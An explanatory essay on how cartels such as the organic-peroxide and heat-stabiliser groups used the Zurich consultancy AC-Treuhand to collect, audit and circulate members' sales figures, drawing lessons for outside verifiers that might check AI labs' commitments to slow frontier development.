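# Third parties that audited data for cartels, and outside verifiers for rival AI labs

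## Why would rivals who distrust each other hire an outsider to check their figures?

A cartel is an agreement among competitors to fix prices, share out customers or limit sales. Its members earn more than they would by competing, at their customers' expense, and most countries forbid such agreements. But the members are still separate firms, and each would like to have the others' business. Several cartels dealt with the resulting mistrust by paying an intermediary, an outside person or firm that collects, checks or passes on information among the members. The best documented is AC-Treuhand, a Zurich consultancy that the European Commission fined for its work with producers of organic peroxides and heat stabilisers, chemicals that go into plastics.

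In 2026 a similar problem arose among AI labs, the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence systems. Leaders of several labs said development should slow so that safety work could keep up. No lab can see whether its rivals are slowing, and none wants to open its own records to them. One proposed remedy is a verifier, an outside evaluator or auditor that checks a lab's claims about its systems or conduct. Cartels tried something like this decades earlier, for a much worse purpose, and the authorities that caught them published a good deal about how it went.

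### What a cartel asks of its members

Suppose five producers can each make a chemical for 60 euros a ton, competition has pushed the price down close to that, and they agree to charge 100. Customers buy less at 100, so the five must sell less in total and agree on how much each gives up. Many cartels do this by giving each member a quota, its allotted share of sales. For 1992, the cartel in lysine, an additive for pig and poultry feed, allotted 73,500 tons of world sales to Ajinomoto, 48,000 to Archer Daniels Midland, and between 6,000 and 37,000 to each of three other producers (Harrington and Skrzypacz 2011, *Private Monitoring and Communication in Cartels*).

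Suppose one of the five secretly sells a large buyer 500 tons beyond its quota at 95 euros a ton. It earns 35 euros on each ton, or 17,500 euros in extra profit. If the buyer would otherwise have bought those tons from the other four at the full price, they lose 20,000 euros between them. The 500 tons are the deviation, the gap between what a member promised and what it did. Every member can make the same calculation, and if they all act on it, the price falls back towards 60 euros.

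Cartel members cannot sue a rival for breaking their agreement, as firms with a lawful contract can. The European Union's founding treaties make prohibited agreements void, and in the United States price-fixing is a crime under the Sherman Act of 1890, so a member that sued a rival for selling too much would be confessing to its own part in the scheme. The members have to detect cheating and respond to it themselves, by cutting their own prices or demanding compensation.

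### Stigler's problem of secret price cuts

In *A Theory of Oligopoly* (1964), the Chicago economist George Stigler assumed that firms in a concentrated industry would like to collude and asked what stops them. His answer was the difficulty of policing the agreement, which he treated as a problem of information. On his account, enforcement is mostly a matter of detecting price cuts, because rivals can match a cut they know about, and then it wins no business. If detection is slow or incomplete, the cartel has to keep its price only a little above the competitive level so that members gain little by cheating. A long detection lag, the time between a breach and the other parties learning of it, therefore costs the members money even if nobody cheats.

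In many industrial markets, seller and buyer settle the price privately, so a cartel member cannot directly see what its rivals charge. A buyer may tell the member about a rival's discount to get it matched, but as Stigler pointed out, buyers will learn to keep quiet if the offer is withdrawn each time they disclose one. Buyers may also invent offers to see what sellers will do. A seller accused of discounting will deny everything or blame a disobedient subordinate. The member is left with its own order book, where it can see that customers have gone.

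Customers also leave for reasons unrelated to cheating, which Stigler grouped together as "random factors". In a later model, published by Edward Green and Robert Porter in 1984 and described by Harrington and Skrzypacz as the standard approach, firms see the market price but not their rivals' output or the state of demand, so a low price could mean either that somebody has oversold or only that demand is weak.

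*Introduction to Stigler's Theory of Oligopoly* (2010) illustrates the same difficulty with a dice game. A player who would expect to lose 15 rounds out of 50 loses 20. Luck alone would produce a result at least that bad about one time in twelve, so an accusation would be rash. Losing 400 rounds out of 1,000 at the same odds would leave no real doubt, but by then the player has already lost those 400 rounds. Stigler thought that waiting for more evidence helps little unless buyers place orders often.

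He also calculated how much business a careful cheat could take. In his model, a firm becomes suspicious when it has lost unusually many of its old customers and one particular rival has gained unusually many of them, a combination that would occur by chance about 10 per cent of the time. With ten sellers, 100 buyers and a 90 per cent chance that a buyer returns to its usual supplier, a price-cutter can take business worth 5.4 per cent of its normal sales from any one rival without making that rival suspicious. By doing this to all nine rivals, it can increase its sales by about 50 per cent without any of them losing enough to be sure that it is cheating.

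If the nine pool their information, the figure drops to just under 29 per cent. This helps a great deal, but even in this simple model the cheat still makes a sizeable gain. Stigler saw another problem, which is that a member of the pool may be the one cutting prices.

### Why the members' own reports are not enough

Stigler thought that the most efficient way to prevent secret price cuts was to fix market shares, inspect each firm's output and make firms that exceed their quotas compensate the rest. A cartel that does this needs firm-level data, meaning figures that show what each named firm did, and the easiest way to get them is to ask the firms.

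A cartel member that has sold more than its quota incriminates itself by reporting honestly, and the larger the penalty, the more it loses by doing so. The International Steel Agreement of 1926, whose terms Harrington and Skrzypacz reproduce, charged a country's producers 4 dollars for each ton above quota and paid them 2 dollars for each ton below it. Producers who were 10,000 tons over would owe 40,000 dollars if they reported truthfully, owe nothing if they reported sales at quota, and collect 20,000 dollars if they reported sales 10,000 tons under. The lysine cartel made members that oversold buy product from those that had undersold, and one member, Cheil, later told the European Commission that it had given the others "misleading" sales figures.

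Self-reports can still be useful. If everyone knows the size of the whole market and the reports add up to less, the group knows that somebody has lied, although not who, and it can threaten to punish everyone when that happens. When nobody knows the total, underreported sales can look like a small market. Harrington and Skrzypacz prove that even then truthful reporting can be each firm's best policy, provided that demand does not swing too much and the compensation payments have the right form. Their result describes what patient firms could sustain in a model, and a nervous member in a volatile market might want stronger assurance.

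Members could inspect each other's books instead. Stigler noted that some colluding groups had done so and judged that it gave "only limited assurance", since the surest evidence of a discount lies with the buyer. It would also show a competitor who the firm's customers are and what they pay, which is what the competitor would need in order to take them if the cartel broke down. (Competition lawyers call the sharing of commercially sensitive data between rivals an information exchange, whether the data pass directly or through a third party.)

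An outsider has no quota to exceed and no use for the customers. It can do four jobs for the members:

- It can collect their figures, so that no firm has to hand them to a rival.
- It can check the figures against invoices or accounts.
- It can circulate the results, either firm by firm or as aggregate data, meaning totals for the whole group from which a firm can work out its own share but not each rival's.
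- It can mediate when the figures show a deviation or when members quarrel over the quotas themselves.

Some intermediaries did more of these jobs than others. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2018), in *Maintaining Privacy in Cartels*, list cartels in plasterboard, copper plumbing tubes and low-density polyethylene whose members reported to a trusted third party and got back only totals. In the heat-stabiliser cartel, according to Busscher, Herz and Vedder in *The Shortest Competition Judgment Ever*, AC-Treuhand also monitored compliance, gave the members a place to meet, shared their data with them and worked out compromises between them. The same paper also suggests a legal motive for hiring it. A member that polices the others may look like the ringleader to the authorities, and a ringleader can lose the immunity that European rules offer to a firm that confesses.

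Of the intermediary's four jobs, only checking deals directly with lies. An intermediary that adds up false figures circulates a false total, and members who trust it may be worse off than if they had stayed suspicious. None of the four jobs includes punishment, which is left to the members.

### The same question among AI labs

An AI lab that promised to limit or delay some work would be tempted to carry on with it. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support tools for slowing automated AI development across the industry. The statement describes each company as under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". Rodriguez (2026) explains in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* that in every week one lab holds back, a rival can release a better model and win customers,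 investors and researchers. She adds that OpenAI revised its safety framework in 2025 so that it could relax its own requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable ones. As Huamani and Chan (2026) observe in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, any lab could slow down tomorrow, but the industry's proposals depend on the other labs slowing down too.

That makes each lab's restraint conditional on facts it cannot see. In November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had delayed by at least six weeks the start of its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. A sceptical newsletter, Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, objected that nobody outside the company had seen the original date or would see when training began. Its writer did believe the date had moved, because Anthropic had mentioned a delay in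 its share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. Still, a rival deciding whether to wait as well would be relying on Anthropic's report about itself, much as the lysine producers relied on Cheil's.

Cheating is harder to detect among AI labs than among the chemical firms. A cartel member's excess sales reduce another firm's orders, which leaves at least a faint trace, but a secret training run takes no customers from anyone until the model goes on sale, which may be months later. The terms of an agreement are also harder to define, because it is easier to count tons than to decide whether a lab's safeguards are adequate. Stigler expected collusion to be less feasible where the parties lack a clear basis for it, and he gave "directions of research" as an example of a nebulous one.

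Direct inspection by rivals is no more attractive to AI labs than it was to chemical companies. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, argues that industry-wide safety rules need verification so that no firm can gain an advantage by secretly breaking them, but that firms fear rivals getting at the core insights behind their lead. These two concerns explain the interest in outside verifiers. Amodei (2026), writing as Anthropic's chief executive in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed embedded evaluators, who are outsiders working inside a lab with continuing access. He called this the key step in making any commitment on pace verifiable. By the end of November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, reported that Anthropic had begun working with some embedded evaluators.

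Rivals hire an outsider to get assurance, which is justified confidence, based on the outsider's check, that a claim is true. If several labs are to hold back together, they need comparable assurance, meaning that each lab is checked against the same standard and with the same depth of access. Otherwise, a lab couldn't tell whether a competitor's clean report reflected good conduct or a shallow check.

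The labs' motives may also make the verifier's task easier than the cartel intermediary's. A cartel member would like to cheat while everyone else complies, but a lab that really fears what it is building might prefer to comply as long as the others do. Game theorists call this an assurance game. Credible reports that rivals were complying could then be enough to keep such a lab compliant, without fines or buy-ins. Outsiders can't easily tell how far any lab's motives fit this description, and the money at stake is a reason for doubt.

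### A different purpose, and a shared danger

The comparison with cartels is about how rivals check on one another. A cartel profits by restricting competition at its customers' expense, while a safety agreement between labs aims to reduce harm to the public, including people who never buy the labs' products.

Such an arrangement may still restrict competition. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a briefing by the law firm Holland & Knight, warns that under the Sherman Act, commitments among labs to slow down can look like competitors agreeing to restrict output or slow innovation. Amodei evidently saw the risk, because he asked for an antitrust waiver so that labs could discuss joint limits, as Miller (2026) recounts in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse".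 The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that the plan would enrich established firms such as Anthropic by burdening newcomers.

Sharing safety findings is risky even when rivals mean well, because the same channel can also carry their release dates and prices. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that four consumers made a more serious allegation in September 2026, when they sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. Citing the companies' public statements, they claimed that the four had agreed to slow AI.

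## How did AC-Treuhand collect, check and circulate the producers' figures?

Organic peroxides are explosive chemicals that makers of plastics and rubber use to start or speed up reactions, for example to harden liquid polyester resin. In 1971 the three main European producers signed a contract to keep their market shares and coordinate price increases. According to the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 10 December 2003* (2003), the arrangement lasted until the end of 1999, and in its final year it covered more than 90 per cent of a European market worth about 250 million euros.

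The three were Akzo, Luperox (which Atochem, later renamed Atofina, absorbed) and Peroxid-Chemie, which the British company Laporte fully controlled from 1992. The European Commission's press release *Commission fines members of organic peroxides cartel* (2003) puts Akzo's European market share at around 43 per cent, Atochem's at 25 and Laporte's at 20. The producers split their contract into sub-arrangements by product and region. France and the United Kingdom had their own until 1992, and Spain had one from the end of 1975 that included a fourth producer, Perorsa. Another followed in 1983 for peroxides that bind polymer chains together. Each sub-arrangement had its own control and compensation, which required several sets of accounts.

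### From Fides to AC-Treuhand

The producers gave this work to Fides Trust, a Swiss company. Under the 1971 contract and a 1975 amendment, the administrator was to calculate how far each producer's market share differed from its quota, tell the members, and keep the secret documents on its premises. Much of what is public about the arrangement comes from *AC-Treuhand AG v Commission of the European Communities* (2008), in which the EU's lower court, the Court of First Instance, ruled on AC-Treuhand's challenge to the Commission's decision.

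In 1993 the managers of one Fides department bought it out, and the department became AC-Treuhand. That November, Fides wrote to its old clients advising them to stay with the department under its new owners. The full German text of the European Commission's decision, *Entscheidung der Kommission vom 10. Dezember 2003* (2003), describes the new firm's ordinary business as running trade associations and compiling market statistics. AC-Treuhand took on the peroxide producers under "agency agreements", which bound it to follow their instructions and keep their affairs confidential.

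AC-Treuhand later objected that the Commission had grouped the two firms together as "Fides/AC-Treuhand". It said it had no company-law tie to Fides and could not be held responsible for what Fides had done since 1971. The distinction affects how to read the evidence, because most of the documents in the case concern Fides. The Commission held AC-Treuhand responsible only from 28 December 1993.

### From sales reports to "pluses and minuses"

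Each producer reported to AC-Treuhand how many tons it had sold in each product category during the past period. AC-Treuhand kept a list of the categories so that all producers classified their sales the same way. A second company, working as AC-Treuhand's sub-agent, audited the reported volumes every three to six months. AC-Treuhand calculated market shares from the figures and sent statistics back to the producers.

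According to AC-Treuhand, the statistics each producer received gave the size of the whole market in the previous quarter or year, along with that producer's own sales and market share. These were aggregate data in the sense used earlier, with no prices, customers' names or information about any particular rival.

AC-Treuhand also compared each producer's share with its quota. *Liability for Aiding and Abetting in EU Competition Cases* (Caruso and Sakkers, 2008) reproduces the Commission's list of AC-Treuhand's tasks, in which these deviations appear as "pluses and minuses". The members used the figures to correct for the deviations, either by having the producer that had oversold compensate the others or by moving customers from one supplier to another until the shares matched the quotas.

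The two calculations are hard to separate in practice. A firm that has every producer's tonnage and quota can find each producer's deviation with one multiplication and one subtraction.

### An invented example

In this invented example, three producers, A, B and C, have quotas of 50, 25 and 25 per cent. In one quarter A sells 5,200 tons, B sells 2,300 and C sells 2,500, a total of 10,000 tons. Their quotas are therefore 5,000, 2,500 and 2,500 tons. A is 200 tons over, B is 200 tons under and C has met its quota, so A owes B compensation for 200 tons.

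Now suppose that A leaves 300 tons out of its report.

| | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quota | 50% | 25% | 25% | 100% |
| True sales (tons) | 5,200 | 2,300 | 2,500 | 10,000 |
| True deviation | +200 | −200 | 0 | 0 |
| Reported sales (tons) | 4,900 | 2,300 | 2,500 | 9,700 |
| Quota, as tons of the reported total | 4,850 | 2,425 | 2,425 | 9,700 |
| Apparent deviation | +50 | −125 | +75 | 0 |

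A's reported surplus has fallen from 200 tons to 50. C, which sold exactly its quota, now appears to have oversold by 75 tons and has to help compensate B, whose claim has fallen from 200 tons to 125. The deviations still add up to zero, as they always do when the intermediary calculates quotas from the reported total, and nobody could tell from the table that 300 tons are missing. If A had hidden 400 tons, it would have appeared exactly on quota, and C would have looked like the only producer over its quota.

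The arithmetic is the same for any number of firms. If *s* is a firm's reported sales, *q* its quota and *S* the reported total, its deviation is *s* − *qS*. Hiding *h* tons lowers both *s* and *S* by *h*, so the firm's apparent deviation falls by only (1 − *q*)*h*. Firm A, with half the market, has to hide two tons to reduce its apparent surplus by one ton. A firm with a quota of 5 per cent reduces its apparent surplus by 0.95 tons for each ton it hides, and because the amounts are small, the other members' figures barely change.

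An auditor who goes to A's offices and adds up its invoices for the quarter will get 5,200 tons, not the 4,900 that A reported. With the total corrected to 10,000, the deviations go back to +200, −200 and 0, and A has to explain itself. A more careful company would hide the invoices for the 300 tons. The auditor could then look for gaps in the invoice numbers, or work out how many tons must have left the site by adding the plant's production to its opening stock and subtracting the closing stock.

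A could also book the 300 tons as a product that the agreement doesn't cover. Every invoice would be present, but the tons would be left out of the quota calculation. The peroxide audits checked sales category by category, which would have made this harder. The Court's judgment includes the audits' frequency and coverage but not which records the sub-agent examined, so it is hard to tell how much they would have caught. The audits took place every three to six months, so even if they were thorough, misreporting could have gone undetected for up to half a year.

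### Pink and red papers, a safe and travel money

AC-Treuhand also produced papers showing the agreed market shares, coloured pink and red to make them easy to tell from other documents. It handed them out at meetings and collected them afterwards, and nobody was allowed to take them off the premises. The members could therefore consult firm-level data together without keeping copies.

AC-Treuhand kept Atochem's and Peroxid-Chemie's originals of the 1971 and 1975 agreements, which proved the whole scheme, in its safe in Switzerland. Peroxid-Chemie's originals stayed there until 2001 or 2002, well after the cartel had ended.

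Travel expenses also risked exposing the meetings. A manager who flies to Zurich normally claims the fare from his employer, and matching claims from three competitors on the same dates could draw an investigator's attention. AC-Treuhand reimbursed the travellers itself, and the Commission told the Court that AC-Treuhand also kept the meetings out of its internal payment orders.

The list that Caruso and Sakkers reproduce includes more tasks. According to it, AC-Treuhand moderated when members quarrelled, advised them on whether to let other firms in and how to avoid detection, and warned them about the legal dangers of their meetings. The list also includes calculating the deviations for the Spanish sub-arrangement and taking an active part in reshaping the cartel in 1998. An intermediary with all these tasks would have been close to a general secretary, a description that AC-Treuhand tried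 to rebut.

### What AC-Treuhand disputed

AC-Treuhand told the Court of First Instance that it was an agent doing clerical work on the producers' instructions, and that most of this work had nothing to do with the cartel. It argued that the official statistics were lawful because they showed each producer only its own share, and that auditing the underlying figures was normal practice for any competent market information system. It said the Commission had confused this lawful system with the cartel's own.

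On this account, Akzo ran the cartel's own system for exchanging figures. Under Fides, the producers had told one another their sales and prices at meetings that Fides helped to run. After 1993 they instead exchanged these figures, broken down by country and customer, through faxes and at separate "working group" meetings. Akzo compiled the detailed statistics, ran these meetings and made sure that members respected their shares. AC-Treuhand said that it took no part in this exchange and did not know of it.

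AC-Treuhand admitted calculating the deviations from the quotas, but only until 1995 or 1996. From 1997 at the latest, it said, the producers calculated them themselves under Akzo's supervision. Akzo had given the Commission documents meant to show that AC-Treuhand was still calculating deviations in 1996 or 1997, but AC-Treuhand replied that Akzo had written those documents.

The Commission listed 63 meetings between the end of December 1993 and the end of the cartel, nine of them in Zurich. AC-Treuhand said that its staff had attended five, and only for part of the time. It added that a former employee, whom the judgment calls Mr S, had attended one more, in the Dutch town of Amersfoort, where only Akzo's representatives were present. Most of the Zurich meetings had an official part, about market statistics, product classification and safety, and an unofficial part. AC-Treuhand said that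 its staff stayed for the official part, where they welcomed the participants, took the minutes and announced the lunch break.

AC-Treuhand attended only five of the 63 meetings, but attendance is a poor measure of how much the cartel relied on it. An intermediary can calculate deviations without being in the room when the members discuss them. Four of the five meetings fell between October 1994 and April 1996, roughly the period in which AC-Treuhand admits to having calculated the deviations. The fifth was on 23 November 1998, five weeks after the Amersfoort meeting. These dates support both AC-Treuhand's claim that its role shrank after 1996 and the Commission's view that the firm was working on the cartel's terms again in the autumn of 1998.

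The argument that the official statistics were harmless is weaker for the early years, because until 1995 or 1996 AC-Treuhand both compiled them and told the members how far each had deviated from its quota. The Commission held that collecting and checking the figures could not be separated from the cartel, because AC-Treuhand knew what the producers wanted them for.

Finally, AC-Treuhand challenged the evidence of the main witness, Akzo, which had escaped a fine by confessing first. AC-Treuhand argued that the rules of the time denied full immunity to a firm that had played the decisive role in a cartel, so Akzo had every reason to make its consultant look like the organiser. It also said that Atochem, Peroxid-Chemie and AC-Treuhand itself had all contradicted Akzo's statement. The Commission answered that the various statements supported one another.

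### What the Court accepted and what it left open

The Court settled less of this than one might expect. It relied on four points that AC-Treuhand had admitted or that neither side contested:

- AC-Treuhand had stored and concealed the originals of the 1971 and 1975 agreements that belonged to Atochem and Peroxid-Chemie.
- It had calculated the deviations and passed them to the members until 1995 or 1996 "at the very least".
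- It had organised and partly attended five meetings with some anti-competitive content, and had been at the Amersfoort meeting, whose purpose was to prepare a proposal on quotas.
- It had regularly repaid travel costs, with the evident aim of leaving no traces in the producers' books.

That was enough for the Court to find that AC-Treuhand had actively and knowingly contributed to the cartel between 1993 and 1999, so it did not go through the remaining disputes in detail. It did not have to determine how large the firm's part had been, because the fine was only 1,000 euros and AC-Treuhand had not contested the amount. It also declined to examine whether the Commission had weighed Akzo's evidence properly, because this would not have changed the outcome.

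The Court therefore never decided whether the official statistics belonged to the cartel, whether AC-Treuhand went on calculating deviations after 1996, or how far it acted as a moderator. The Commission made findings on these points, but AC-Treuhand, which had an obvious interest in the matter, denied them. The basic facts about the checking are more certain because they come largely from AC-Treuhand's own account. It received reports in tons, its sub-agent audited them, and for at least two years it told the members which of them were over or under their quotas.

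### Why the cartel broke up in 1999

According to the European Commission, the cartel went through "frictions" in 1992 and ended in 1999 after its members tried and failed to agree on quotas. Some of the sub-arrangements had already lapsed.

Mr S and Akzo's representatives met in Amersfoort on 19 October 1998 to prepare their proposal on quotas. Eight days later the producers held an unofficial meeting in a Zurich hotel conference room booked by AC-Treuhand, and they met there again in November. By the end of 1999, after at least a year of trying, they had no agreement. Akzo's representatives met Commission officials on 7 April 2000 and reported the cartel.

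Better figures would probably not have saved it. In the invented example, an audit can show that A had 52 per cent of the market, but not whether A ought to have 50 per cent or 55. A producer that has built a new plant or won new customers will want a larger quota, which has to come out of its rivals' quotas, and they can argue about this even when they all accept the audited sales figures. A mediator may help, and the Commission thought AC-Treuhand had tried to mediate. AI labs could face the same difficulty if they trust a verifier's findings but disagree about how much each should hold back.

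It is also unclear how much the cartel needed an outsider for the calculations. If AC-Treuhand's account of 1996 is true, the three producers policed their quotas for another three years with faxes and Akzo's statistics. AC-Treuhand argued that the members or another consultancy could have replaced it at any time. That may be right for three firms, one much larger than the others, but replacing it would be harder in a cartel of seven or eight.

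### The heat-stabiliser cartels

AC-Treuhand's other well-documented clients made heat stabilisers, which keep PVC plastic from breaking down when manufacturers heat it. They formed two cartels with overlapping membership. One covered tin stabilisers, used mainly in rigid and plasticised PVC, and ran from 1987 to 2000. The other covered epoxidised soybean oil (ESBO) and related esters, which also soften the plastic, and ran from 1991 to 2000. The products went into bottles, food packaging, flooring and credit cards, and the combined European market was worth about 121 million euros, according to the European Commission's press release *Antitrust* (2009).

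The tin cartel began in February 1987 with Akzo, Baerlocher and Ciba, at meetings that Fides organised. Other producers joined for various periods. The Commission later named seven producers in the tin cartel and eight in the cartel for ESBO and esters. AC-Treuhand took over both groups from Fides in 1993.

The European Commission's *Décision de la Commission du 11.11.2009* (2009), published in French, describes AC-Treuhand's methods at length. Many names and quotations are blacked out, so readers often learn that one producer confirmed a point but not which one.

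It is unclear how often the groups met. According to the press release, the tin group met in Zurich every month and the ESBO group every quarter. In the decision, however, those are the intervals at which AC-Treuhand collected sales figures, and one participant recalled meetings only twice a year. The Commission had evidence of more than 160 meetings and dinners for both cartels between 1987 and 2000. Monthly meetings of the tin group alone would come to about that many, even without dinners, so the group probably met less often than the press release suggests.

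### Monthly figures and yearly audits

In the tin cartel's early days, each founding member received a quota based on its sales in the previous year. The members then reported their sales, in tons for each country, to an AC-Treuhand employee, who calculated each member's market share and its deviation from the quota. According to the Commission, the firm also collected data on prices.

AC-Treuhand regularly told all the members how far each one was from its quota, so every member received direct firm-level data on the others. Between mailings, members could telephone AC-Treuhand for the latest figures, including these deviations. Charts of the main results stayed on display throughout each meeting.

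The figures were unverified when they came in. About once a year, an AC-Treuhand employee visited the members' premises to carry out what the Commission calls checks or "audits". If a member sold too much and reported it, the others would know within a month or a quarter, but if it lied, they might not find out for a year.

One small producer told the European Commission that it could conceal its growth to avoid trouble with the other members. Its size might have mattered because, as in the invented example, a small firm removes nearly all of its surplus by leaving it out of the report, and the missing tons are too few to make anyone else's figures look odd.

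Basing quotas on past sales may have given firms a reason not to underreport. A firm that hid 300 tons of sales this year could not use them to claim a larger quota next year. The strength of this incentive would depend on whether the members kept to the formula when they renegotiated.

In 1996 the members decided to do without the audits, so AC-Treuhand stopped sending people to inspect their books. Its fees went down that year as a result. It charged once a year at first and later every six months, but the Commission's passage on the fees gives no sums. The members kept paying for the other services, so AC-Treuhand continued to collect figures and circulate deviations.

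The cartels lasted about four more years. Their members may have dropped the audits because they had come to trust one another's reports, because the audits found too little to justify the cost, or because some of them did not want auditors visiting. The firms being audited decided whether the audits continued. In the peroxide cartel, where Akzo was also a member, AC-Treuhand says it stopped calculating deviations at about the same time.

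### Handing over customers, country by country

A member of the heat-stabiliser cartels that had sold more than its quota could either reduce its deliveries to a particular customer or give up that customer to a member that was below quota. Both methods corrected the imbalance without competitors having to pay each other.

The members also fixed prices in a way that made cheating easier to notice. They assigned certain customers to a designated supplier and agreed on a "protective price", the lowest that any other member could quote to that customer. In an invented example, Ciba is the designated supplier of a bottle maker and the protective price is 5 euros a kilo. Akzo may send the bottle maker an offer to make the market look competitive, but it must quote at least 5 euros. If the bottle maker then leaves Ciba for Akzo, Ciba has good reason to suspect that Akzo went below 5. This makes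 it easier to tell a rival's secret discount from ordinary bad luck, the difficulty that Stigler described, but only for the customers on the list.

AC-Treuhand's meetings dealt with Europe as a whole. To apply what they had agreed there, the members organised their own "country meetings". Ciba and Baerlocher took the initiative in Germany and Italy, while Harcros (later Akcros) and Baerlocher's British subsidiary hosted the meetings in England. The participants, often more junior managers who dealt with the local market, discussed how to carry out the quotas and price increases in their area and agreed on further prices if necessary. For customers with plants in several countries, the members set volumes country by country. These meetings probably also served as a rough check on the reports to AC-Treuhand in Zurich, because local sales managers tend to know which suppliers deliver to which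 factories.

AC-Treuhand mediated disputes. It denied the Commission's similar findings in the peroxide case, and the Court left those findings alone.

### White papers, pink papers and red papers

The meetings usually took place at AC-Treuhand's offices the day after a dinner. AC-Treuhand sent out the invitations, the programme and an attendance form, and booked the hotels and restaurants. According to a note written in early 2000, which inspectors found at one of the companies, the members met in Switzerland because they believed the Commission could not carry out inspections there.

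AC-Treuhand used paper of three colours, including pink and red. The pink papers showed how each member's quota and sales had changed and exactly how many tons its sales deviated from its quota. The red papers were the real minutes, which recorded discussions of price increases, market shares and particular customers. AC-Treuhand handed out both at the meeting and collected them at the end. The Commission writes in one place that the sheets were then destroyed and in another that they stayed on AC-Treuhand's premises, which may mean that the firm kept a master copy.

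The white papers were the official minutes, which members could take home. They covered only the lawful part of the conversation. AC-Treuhand regularly added topics and documents that members had never discussed at the meeting, to make the minutes more convincing. One producer maintained that it had only ever received white papers, and that these contained industry statistics.

The members also used meetings of CEFIC, the European chemical industry's trade association, as cover. They all belonged to CEFIC and attended about 47 meetings of its subgroups between 1986 and 2000, and they used these occasions to talk about prices, volumes and customers. The Commission accepted that CEFIC did not know they were doing this.

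The system was vulnerable because participants could copy down what was on the coloured sheets, and several did. After Chemtura, one of the producers, confessed in return for immunity, inspectors searched company offices in February 2003 and found handwritten notes. They could compare two participants' notes on the meeting of 12 March 1998 with AC-Treuhand's official minutes and see how much the minutes had left out.

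## What did intermediaries do in other cartels, and did their checks stop cheating?

AC-Treuhand collected figures, calculated deviations, hid papers and, at least among the heat-stabiliser producers, settled quarrels. The outsiders that other cartels used generally did less. *How Do Cartels Operate?* (Harrington, 2006) describes about 20 cartels, nearly all from European Commission decisions issued between 2000 and 2004. Almost all of them divided up sales in some way and checked compliance mainly through members' own reports. Some gave the bookkeeping to a member. A manager at Ajinomoto, the largest lysine producer, compiled monthly "scorecards" of all five producers' sales, and the graphite electrode makers chose one member, Tokai, to run their "Central Monitoring System".

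### How many cartels used a third party

Sugaya and Wolitzky cite counts from a table by the economists Robert Marshall and Leslie Marx, which covers 22 major industrial cartels that the European Commission ruled on from 2000 to 2005. Nineteen of the 22 allocated customers, territories or market shares to their members, and 11 of those 19 used a third party. The remaining three cartels did neither.

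This would be expected if cartels hire outsiders to police an allocation, but it rests on only three cases. If the 11 third parties had been assigned at random among the 22 cartels, there would be about a one-in-nine chance that none of those three cartels had one. Sugaya and Wolitzky say that none of the correlations they report is statistically significant and that the classifications behind them are "highly subjective".

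The kind of allocation seems to have made little difference to whether a cartel used an outsider. Seven of the 12 cartels that divided customers or territories used one, as did four of the seven that fixed only market shares. One might expect the first group to need an outsider less, because a firm that is supposed to supply a particular customer notices when the customer buys elsewhere.

The authorities caught all 22 cartels. Harrington warns that these may be the less effective ones, and that the decisions give mainly the prosecutor's side. The effect on the count of third parties is hard to guess. An outsider creates more documents and potential witnesses, which could make a cartel easier to catch. But a very good outsider might keep the cartel hidden, so the best examples would be missing.

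### What the members sent and what they got back

The cases differ in what the members handed over, whether anyone checked it and how much detail came back.

| Cartel | What members reported | Check on the figures | What members got back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copper plumbing tubes, early years | Deliveries by country, to one individual | No known check | A spreadsheet of the producers' figures |
| Copper plumbing tubes, from 1998 | Sales volumes, to the World Bureau of Metal Statistics | No known check | Totals only |
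| Plasterboard in Germany, mid-1980s | Sales volumes, to a consultancy | No known check | Each firm's own market share |
| Plasterboard in Germany, from late 1996 | Quarterly sales, to an independent consultant | No known check | Totals only |
| Low-density polyethylene | Firm-level data, to a consulting firm | Unclear | Totals only |
| Isostatic graphite in Italy | Sales volumes, on a shared calculator | No known check | The total |
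| Citric acid | Monthly tonnage by region, to the office of the trade association's president | Yearly audit by Swiss accountants | Each firm's tonnage by region |
| Vitamins A and E | Monthly sales by country, mostly to one another | Independent verification, according to Harrington, who gives no details | Each firm's sales, for comparison with its quota |

The copper-tube producers changed how they shared data several times. Between five and nine firms took part from 1988 to 2001, with roughly 65 to 80 per cent of a European market worth about a billion euros. At first, each sent its delivery figures every month or quarter to an individual, whose name the European Commission withheld, and he put them in a spreadsheet. From around 1993 the producers used data from their trade association, the International Wrought Copper Council. Contacts became less frequent between late 1994 and July 1997,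 according to the Commission's *Copper Plumbing Tubes* (2004), although some firms exchanged figures directly in 1996 to revive the cartel. On 1 January 1998 they began reporting through the World Bureau of Metal Statistics, which sent back only aggregate data.

So the members received less detail just as the cartel was becoming more active again. They had other ways of watching one another. Each national market had a "market leader", a producer that decided on price changes there and monitored whether the others respected them. Until at least 1995, tubes also needed a separate certification label for each country, which made foreign supplies easier to notice. A producer that made an offer to another's customer could expect an immediate phone call asking for an explanation. (Why a cartel might actually prefer to hide firm-level data from its members is a separate question, which the next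 section takes up.)

The makers of isostatic graphite, a material used in semiconductor production, pooled their sales figures without an outsider. At their meetings on the Italian market, they passed round a calculator and each participant entered his company's sales. The Commission says this let everyone see the total but not any one company's figure. It doesn't explain what stopped the second person from reading the first person's figure off the display. The first person could have hidden his figure by starting with a secret random number and subtracting it at the end, but the procedure still wouldn't have stopped anyone from entering a false figure. The participants didn't keep their prices secret. One member, UCAR, told the Commission that they stated what they had been quoting to each customer and often argued about who had gone lower.

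Much less is public about the consulting firm that served the makers of low-density polyethylene, a common plastic.

Each member of the citric acid cartel reported its tonnage for Europe, North America and the rest of the world by the seventh of each month to the office of the president of ECAMA, the producers' trade association. The office then phoned every member with each firm's figures. Archer Daniels Midland (ADM), which belonged to both the citric acid and lysine cartels, recommended a similar system to the lysine producers and told them that Swiss accountants audited its citric acid figures every year.

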